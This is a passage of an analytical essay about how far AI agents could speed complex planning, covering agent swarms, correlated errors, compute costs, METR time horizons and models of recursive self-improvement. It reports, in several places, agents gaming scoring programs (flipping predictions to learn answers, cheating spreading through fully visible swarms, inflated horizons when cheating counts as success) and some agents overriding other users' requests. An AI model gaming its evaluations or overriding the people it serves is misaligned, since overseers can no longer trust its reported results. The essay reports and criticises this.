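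This is a striking result for the agents, but it doesn't measure the gain from copying, because nobody reported how far a single agent would have got in 800 hours. The comparison with people is also uneven. The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and some exploited this, for example by flipping one prediction at a time and watching the score to learn the right answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test.

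A variation on the experiment gives better evidence about copies. In the main run, the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or looking at the model's internal workings. Without these, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Identical copies with identical instructions tend to duplicate each other's work. Giving agents a detailed, fixed workflow didn't help either, and they did worse than agents that chose their own steps.

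The agents' methods also transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on coding. When the researchers tried one of the stronger methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect the reason was their simple set-up, since they tried only one way of getting judgements from the model.

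Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. This limits what we can conclude about planning. Nine agents can make fast progress when a computer grades every attempt within hours, but a hospital supply plan can't be graded that way. Although software can calculate the mileage of a route, nobody can check in advance whether a supplier will deliver as promised.

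### Trading tokens for time

The philosopher Toby Ord examined the gain from adding agents in *Swarm Scaling*, a September 2026 essay that Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 475*. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time, at twice the cost to the customer.

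Each added copy contributes less as the group grows. By Ord's estimate, ten times as many agents achieve only what one agent could achieve with three to five times as many tokens. If the pattern held for larger groups, a thousand agents would match one agent with 27 to 125 times as many tokens. In the ten-billion-fold projection, ten billion copies working on one problem would match one agent with between 59,000 and 10 million times as many. No one has tested anything near that scale, so these last figures only show how much the diminishing gain could matter. The loss applies only to copies that share a task, not to copies doing separate jobs.

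One reason for the loss is that many steps have to wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network in which a step can start only when all the steps it builds on are finished. For example, no agent can plan delivery routes until the warehouses have been chosen, however many agents are free. Another reason is communication. If every agent talks to every other, 20 agents need 190 links and 200 agents need 19,900. A central coordinator reduces this to one link per agent. Genewein and colleagues think AI organisations could be more centralised than human ones, because an AI manager could in effect talk to every worker.

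Whether a swarm helps depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. *SPD-RAG* (2026) reports that an early version of the study found that teams with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on work that divides easily. On other tasks, performance fell by as much as 70%, according to Huxiu's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026), a Chinese article on agent swarms. Teams were much less likely to help once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks, so copies may add less as models get better at working alone.

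Copies can divide a search for information effectively. The Chinese company Moonshot trained a coordinating model to hand out pieces of a job to copies working in parallel. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, a company blog post, reports that the copies produced answers 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and that the score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, rose from 60.6 to 78.4.

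Splitting a job among agents also splits up the information they need. Anthropic tested this with groups of Claude agents, in research that 冷眸 (2026) summarizes in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*. When the researchers scattered the key facts among the members, even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts. In the port example, the agent that hears about a strike may not be the one choosing the shipping firm.

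Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy.

Copies share their weights, but their instructions may differ, which weakens Bostrom's idea of a "copy clan" whose members never have conflicting goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user an agent and had the agents share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four test settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clear priorities helped the agents that shared a budget. Copies that all plan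 for one hospital network should have less trouble than copies that each represent a different hospital.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents helps solve many problems sooner far more than it helps solve harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He admits there is less experimental evidence than he would like. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is at least some evidence against his argument, but it can't refute it, since no one knows whether fewer agents working longer would have succeeded.

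Coordination between agents may also improve. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had expected people to spend years working out how to organise agents. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he concludes that he was wrong, because AI can learn to organise work too. The time saved by adding agents today may therefore understate what later models could save.

### Shared errors

A committee of twenty people catches mistakes partly because its members have had different careers, whereas copies of one model have all had the same training. If that training gave the model a wrong estimate of how long customs clearance takes, a thousand copies will probably give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation.

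A standard formula from statistics shows how much this reduces the gain. Suppose *n* copies each estimate the same quantity, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging the copies' answers is as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent estimators, and a thousand are worth just under ten. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than two.

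*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a small trial to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and whether that number keeps rising as the team grows or levels off. An operator could run such a trial with twenty instances before paying for two thousand. The title refers to an old finding that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone.

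Communication can make shared errors worse. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, ran swarms of 32 coding agents on a hard optimization problem and varied only how much of each other's work they could see. When every agent saw all the others' programs and scores, most quickly copied one program that was only slightly ahead, and progress stalled. After that point, swarms in which each agent saw only three or six others gained 5 to 16 times as much on a separate test.

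Full visibility also spread cheating. Once one agent found a way to game the scoring program, nearly all the others copied it, and over 90% of the late gains disappeared on the separate test. This happened in all four fully visible runs, but cheating stayed contained in 12 of the 13 runs with sparser networks. The experiment had only a few runs per condition, but Wen and colleagues likewise found that agents did better when kept apart, in their case by separate starting points.

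Working independently can also make errors worse. *SPD-RAG*, citing the same early study of agent teams, reports that agents without a coordinator amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with one. It is sensible to let copies develop ideas separately and have something else check the results, preferably a different model or a person who knows the port.

### The port plan with more instances

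In the port example, faster thinking cut the desk work from 180 hours to 18. With 60 hours of waiting, the whole plan took 78 hours. Suppose the operator now runs ten times as many instances and can divide half of the desk work among them. That half shrinks from nine hours to 0.9, and the other half still takes nine. The desk work now takes 9.9 hours and the whole plan 69.9, a saving of just over 10%.

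That assumes no loss from coordination. If ten times as many instances are worth only three to five times as much, as Ord estimates, the divisible half takes between 1.8 and 3 hours, and the total is between 70.8 and 72 hours. Even with unlimited instances and perfect coordination, the total would be 69 hours.

The operator could instead use the same instances to draw up ten different plans. Each plan takes 18 desk hours, but all ten are ready at the same time. Suppose the costs of workable plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200,000. The cheapest of ten independent plans would then cost, on average, about $310,000 less than a typical one. With a hundred plans, the saving would be about $500,000. But plans from copies of one model will resemble each other. If their costs have a correlation of 0.75, the savings halve.

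Copies that start from different assumptions should find more varied plans. One might keep the existing suppliers at any price, another might avoid the coast, and a third might ration the scarcest drugs. Anthropic's research on groups of agents shows how much such differences can matter. 冷眸 reports that a group of agents that coordinated its search for security flaws in open-source software found 266, while agents searching separately found 21. This was partly because the coordinated group searched more widely and wrote about four times as many tokens. Within the same directories, the two approaches cost about the same per flaw, yet only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

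Having more plans also means having to choose among them. If every copy underestimates the delay at customs, the plan that looks cheapest may be the one that depends on customs most. The outsiders' answers can help because they test the plans against facts that no copy could have worked out.

Extra copies are particularly useful during the 60 hours of waiting, when the planners would otherwise have little to do. The copies could prepare a revised plan for each of the ten most likely disruptions. When a supplier dropped out in the earlier example, a machine that did desk work faster needed 1.9 hours to revise the plan, including an hour's wait for a replacement to answer. If a copy had already prepared a plan without that supplier, the new plan would be ready as soon as the replacement replied, after about an hour.

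## How to weigh freedom from sleep, food and ageing against what computers need

A full-time planner works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A machine that ran all week would have 4.2 times as many working hours, even if the planner never got tired. But computers have needs too, and a model that runs all week may still lose track of its task.

### What each biological limit costs

Sleep and food explain only half of the gap. Sleeping eight hours a night takes 56 hours a week, and meals take about eight. The other 64 hours go to family, travel, housework and leisure, and people can give up some of that time in an emergency. The table below uses round, illustrative figures to estimate the effect of each limit.

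| Limit | Assumption | Working time it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Eight hours a night | 56 hours a week |
| Food | A little over an hour a day | 8 hours a week |
| Illness | Eight sick days a year | 64 hours a year, about 3% |
| Education | 22 years before a 40-year career | 6.6 months for each year worked |
| Ageing and death | Retirement at 62, death at 80 | 5.4 months for each year worked |
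| Staff turnover | People leave after four years, and replacements work at half speed for six months | 3 months in every four years, about 6% |

Five weeks of holiday and eight sick days would cut the planner's working year from 2,080 hours to 1,816. A machine that never stopped would have 8,760, or 4.8 times as many.

Over six weeks, sleep matters far more than the rest. The planners finished their education long ago, and if five of the twenty leave each year, the chance that anyone leaves during the job is a little under half. Education matters when an organisation suddenly needs more planners. Sotala notes that a person needs two or even three decades to become productive, while an operator can copy a trained model. The delay is a bigger handicap than the expense, because the $216,000 to $252,000 he cites for raising an American child over 18 years comes to only about $3 per hour of a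 40-year career.

Operators of models also face a kind of staff turnover. Developers retire old versions, and the operator has to test whether the replacement follows the same instructions in the same way.

Organisations such as hospitals and airlines already work around sleep with shifts. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 teams, or 84 people instead of the twenty port planners. Each shift change takes time and loses some information, so the machine keeps an advantage, but a much smaller one than it has over one person.

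### How tired people plan

Lack of sleep damages planning more than some other kinds of thinking. In *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making*, Harrison and Horne (1999) had ten people play a marketing game in which conditions kept changing. Each person played once after normal sleep and once after 32 to 36 hours awake. Without sleep, they played far worse, repeating decisions that no longer worked and struggling to recognise that the situation had changed, although their scores on a critical reasoning test held up. The sample was small, but planners need the same ability to adapt when, for example, a supplier drops out.

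Milder sleep loss adds up. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, limited some of their 48 volunteers to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, these volunteers did as badly on some tests of attention and memory as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. They felt only slightly sleepy, so they were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined.

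Long hours also bring diminishing returns. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) analysed records of British munitions workers from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that. People who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56. If planners followed the same pattern, a team that went from 40 hours a week to 70 would get at most about 1.4 times as much done, rather than 1.75 times. Making shells is very different from planning, so the exact thresholds may not carry over.

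### Electricity, chips and money

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the whole body on about 100 watts at rest. The brain also uses energy at night and on weekends, so someone who works 40 hours a week uses about 84 watt-hours of brain energy for each hour worked.

Google's paper *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. This includes the AI chips, their host computers, idle machines kept in reserve and data-centre cooling, but not training, the internet connection or the user's device. Counting only the active AI chips would give 0.10 watt-hours. A brain would use 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds, and the energy behind one hour of a planner's work would power 350 such prompts.

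But a median prompt is a short exchange, while an agent working on a plan may call the model thousands of times. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B offers another way to estimate power use. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100 chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 16,000 chips would draw at most 20.4 megawatts, not counting the building's cooling. Divided among the 9,000 to 160,000 instances those chips could run, that maximum is about 130 to 2,300 watts each, or 6 to 113 times the power a brain uses.

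Each instance also writes much faster than a person. At 50 tokens a second, it would use between 3.4 and 60 joules per word, while an advanced typist's brain uses about 10. The machine might therefore use anywhere from a third as much energy per word as the brain to six times as much, though this comparison excludes silent thought.

Most of the cost of AI work comes from chips, data centres and the developer's other expenses, and only a small part from electricity. Even at 2,300 watts, an instance would use about 23 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The nine Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment cost $22 an hour each, including the experiments they ran.

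Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that coding agents for some top AI researchers cost up to $23,000 a day. At $22 an hour per agent, that would keep about 44 agents running around the clock. But Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard tests has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year since 2023.

Machines also break down. While Meta was training Llama 3.1 405B, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. But the run used more than 16,000 chips, and one failure could stop them all. At the same rate per chip, a planner running on a single eight-chip server would be interrupted about once every nine months, and it could restart from its saved notes.

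A shortage of computing power may be harder to fix than a breakdown. Anthropic warns that chip manufacturing, electricity grid expansion or the connections between chips could limit AI progress, which would also slow any attempt by an AI to improve itself. Even a hospital network with money to spend may have to compete with other customers for computing time.

### How a tireless model loses track

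A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once (its context window), partly because that text takes up memory. At half a megabyte per token, a million tokens would fill about 500 gigabytes, more than the memory of six H100 chips. A faster model reaches its limit sooner. At 750 tokens a second, it would write a million tokens in 22 minutes.

When a language model's context window fills up, the software usually replaces older text with a summary or starts a new instance that reads the saved notes. Sotala describes a similar remedy for a human mind uploaded to a computer. Once the upload tires, its operator could replace it with a copy saved while it was fresh. The language model's remedy works only if the summary or notes contain what matters. If they leave out that a warehouse has no refrigeration, the model may send vaccines there.

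Errors also accumulate. If a plan has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the plan, the whole plan has a 37% chance of being right. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%, but a plan with 1,000 steps would be back at 37%. People make mistakes too, and for any planner the outcome depends on how often it notices an error and repairs it before other steps rely on it.

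### Measuring how long a task a model can manage

The best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

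The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ). Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task. The people METR times are also new to each project, so a two-hour task might take much less time for an employee who already knows the system.

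Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used then.

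In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 50% horizon would reach six working weeks around the middle of 2027.

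The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single figure. The times people take on long tasks are mostly estimates. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its earlier set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

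The way cheating is scored can affect the result even more. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted apparent cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success. The lower figure is more useful for judging a planner, because tricking a scoring program doesn't accomplish a real task such as getting medicine to a hospital.

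Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it risky to extend the trend to tasks lasting months.

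### Why half the time isn't good enough

Few hospitals would accept a supply plan with a 50% chance of failure. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that users need higher reliability when success is hard to verify and failure would be serious, as when moving a big ship. METR also reports time horizons at 80% reliability, which in its original study were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. For GPT-5, the forum writer tdko gives horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

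If a model made errors at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The real drop is larger, probably because some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

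If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of eight hours. Extending the same curve would give horizons of about 80 minutes at 95% and 12 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result, so the last two figures are only a rough guide.

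Real work also seems to be harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's agents performed on research tasks from its staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share the agents completed without human help. The last two rows below come from fitting METR's curve to those percentages, using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the typical task length.

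| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours completed | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours completed | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. A curve fitted to two points is crude, especially for tasks far shorter than either, and staff may have given the agents harder work as they improved. Still, the result fits the argument in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do reliably in practice. According to Faisal, Naam estimates the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

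These comparisons may somewhat underrate the models. A task counts against an agent if a person had to step in at all, even if a one-sentence correction was enough, and people also need help with unfamiliar work.

Tests that require judgement support the same conclusion, however. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The newest models came closer than those of a year earlier, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rated "borderline above the bar". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Planning a region's hospital supplies requires a lot of this judgement, so METR's main figure probably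 overstates how well AI would do it.

### The port plan with overnight work

In the port example, faster steps and more copies cut the desk work from 180 hours to 9.9. With the 60 hours of waiting added, the job would take almost nine working days if the machine ran only during office hours.

But the machine can do its desk work at night. If the operator starts it at 5 p.m. on a Monday, it can count the stocks, draft routes and have its questions ready for the shipping firms by nine the next morning. Each night, it works the day's answers into the plan. The outsiders still need their 60 hours, which take 7.5 office days, so the plan is ready around midday on Thursday of the following week. The job takes about eight working days, compared with thirty for the human team.

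All the desk work is now done overnight, so a faster model or more copies would finish the plan sooner only if they also reduced the waiting.

People working in shifts could, in theory, come close to this. The original job takes 240 hours, or ten days around the clock. If 84 planners worked in relay, handed over perfectly and always had desk work to do while the outsiders' offices were closed, they could finish by 5 p.m. on the same Thursday. Their schedule would have almost no slack, whereas the machine would use only 9.9 of the 176 hours available outside office hours.

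The model may need some of the spare time to fix mistakes. Suppose the operator divides the 3,600 person-hours of desk work into 450 pieces of eight hours each, and the model gets 80% of them right. That leaves 90 faulty pieces. The model has plenty of time to redo them before the plan is due, but it or someone else has to find them first. A check of warehouse records might reveal a wrong stock count overnight, but a mistaken belief that a supplier is reliable might not be discovered until the delivery fails to arrive.

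## How to tell whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

So far, the machine planning around the closed port has been the same model throughout. A general intelligence that could do AI research might also work on its own successor, which could then do that research better. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion depends on this loop, but such a loop can run for years with smaller gains each time. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how much harder the next one is to find.

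### Better tools and better improvers

Not every improvement an AI makes helps it make further improvements. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found some that cut the training time of large language models by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). That saves a day on a 100-day training run, but it hardly makes the next search for algorithms any easier.

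A system can also improve itself greatly and then stop. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself. It never became better at designing learning programs, so its progress could not compound. Progress speeds up only if a system gets better at improving itself, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making further improvements.

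Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI self-improvement could happen. An AI could write better code and designs for its successors. It could produce proofs, software and worked solutions for later models to learn from. Or groups of agents could specialise, then use the resources they save to specialise further.

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight AI help with research to full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask more narrowly whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". Full automation does not guarantee it, because machines, like people, can run out of easy ideas.

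### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out how fast self-improvement could speed up, in an argument that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs then take over designing them. After the first doubling, the AIs think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes only one year. The third takes six months, the fourth takes three, and the total never exceeds four years. In theory, the computers become infinitely fast by then.

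Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other. A planner that ran a thousand times faster might still miss the same options, and machines that each design a more intelligent successor might take ten years to do so.

Chalmers also combines gains in speed and intelligence. If each generation needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both quantities grow without limit within four years. Speed grows much faster than intelligence, though. After ten generations, with less than two days of the four years left, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

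Most recent models track the efficiency of AI software, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. As Ord points out, these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence. He considers them a rough lower bound, since an AI could also choose to work on making its successors smarter.

### The arithmetic of doublings

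Solomonoff's timetable assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. In practice, later improvements usually take more. How much more depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The length of each doubling then follows in three steps:

1. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
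2. The next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did.
3. Twice as many researchers therefore need 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long to complete it.

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and if it is below 1, each is longer. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | Months if *r* = 0.7 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 1.5 |
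|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16.2 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 119 | 60 | 40 |

With *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, so the total time approaches 12/(1 − 0.794), or about 58 months, however many doublings follow. With *r* at 0.7, the total time has no such limit. Progress never stops, but ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, take 53 years, compared with 52 months at *r* = 1.5.

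These very different futures would look similar at first. After two years, the software would be about 3.4 times as efficient with *r* at 0.7, 4 times with *r* at 1 and 4.9 times with *r* at 1.5. Published estimates of how fast algorithms now improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year, so differences this small would be hard to detect. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats improvements as separate events that arrive at random times, and in that model a few lucky discoveries could look like the start of an explosion.

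The current pace of progress also doesn't show whether self-improvement would speed up or fade. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one used for epidemics. Above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it shrinks. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, for example if a company hires many good researchers. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

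### Why no real process reaches infinity

The 58-month limit comes from treating improvement as continuous, but real AI research goes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and proves that growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless it shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number of rounds fit into 58 months, and each adds a finite amount.

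Training runs for leading models can take three months or more. Suppose each new model doubles efficiency and takes at least three months to train. With *r* at 1.5, each doubling would take less time than the last until the seventh, which would take exactly three months, as would every later one. By month 58 the software would be about 1,000 times as efficient, a large but finite gain. But a single new model could bring more than one doubling, so progress might still speed up after the time between models had stopped shrinking.

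Physical limits would also matter eventually. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, chips can run only so fast, and any given task must require some minimum amount of computing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

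### Published estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, *r* was about 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to infer whether self-improvement would keep speeding up.

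Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, so the data for the first two areas are also compatible with fading.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of the central estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster about 17 months after full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume that nothing else slows progress.

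Their calculation uses two numbers where the table above uses one. λ measures how much the pace of research rises with the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is *r*. Their averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 2^(1.01 − 1.40), or 76%, as long as the last. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers get more than twice as much done. Economists usually assume they get less than twice as much done, because people duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the result depends much more on whether *r* is above 1 than on whether λ is.

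Several problems affect the estimates themselves:

- Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period that the data cover. Some algorithms, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale. Part of what looks like a return to research may be a return to bigger computers, which would make *r* too high.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, which would make *r* too low.
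- Ho and Whitfill count research effort by the number of people who published papers in a field. This could push *r* either way, depending on which neighbouring fields the count includes.
- The models have been checked against research workforces that grew by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

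That last jump could reduce λ sharply. Ord estimates that ten times as many agents on one task are worth only three to five times as much, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5 to 0.7. This estimate probably understates what extra researchers would add, because a research programme divides into separate projects more easily than a single task does. But nobody has evidence about what happens when a research field grows a thousandfold in a year.

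The literature is also small and its authors overlap. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought co-wrote an influential 2025 paper on the question with Daniel Eth, and both also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates above and two of the other main analyses. Agreement among these works is therefore not independent confirmation.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different method, which doesn't require full automation. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, and assume that *r* is 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. Based on engineers' own reports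 of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per point, and they consider even that an overestimate.

This suggests that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is close to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall below 8%, so 9% would be enough.

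### Whether clever researchers can do without more chips

All these calculations assume that more thinking produces more progress, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a million times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. When it is below 1, extra researchers soon add very little. The table assumes the two inputs start out equally important and shows what happens when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing stays fixed.

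| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times |
| 0 | none |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law when half of a job can be sped up, so even an infinite number of researchers would only double the output.

Whitfill and Wu show why the conclusion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, a limited supply of chips doesn't stop the loop, and progress accelerates as long as *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, the loop explodes only if better algorithms make further ones so much easier to find that a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion. They consider that fairly implausible, and the historical record they draw on supports their view.

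They then tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

But experiments have to grow with models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help in this version, because they make experiments and the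 largest training runs cheaper by the same proportion, and companies respond by making those runs bigger.

The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. A constant error would matter little, but if the ratio changed over the years, it could badly distort the second result.

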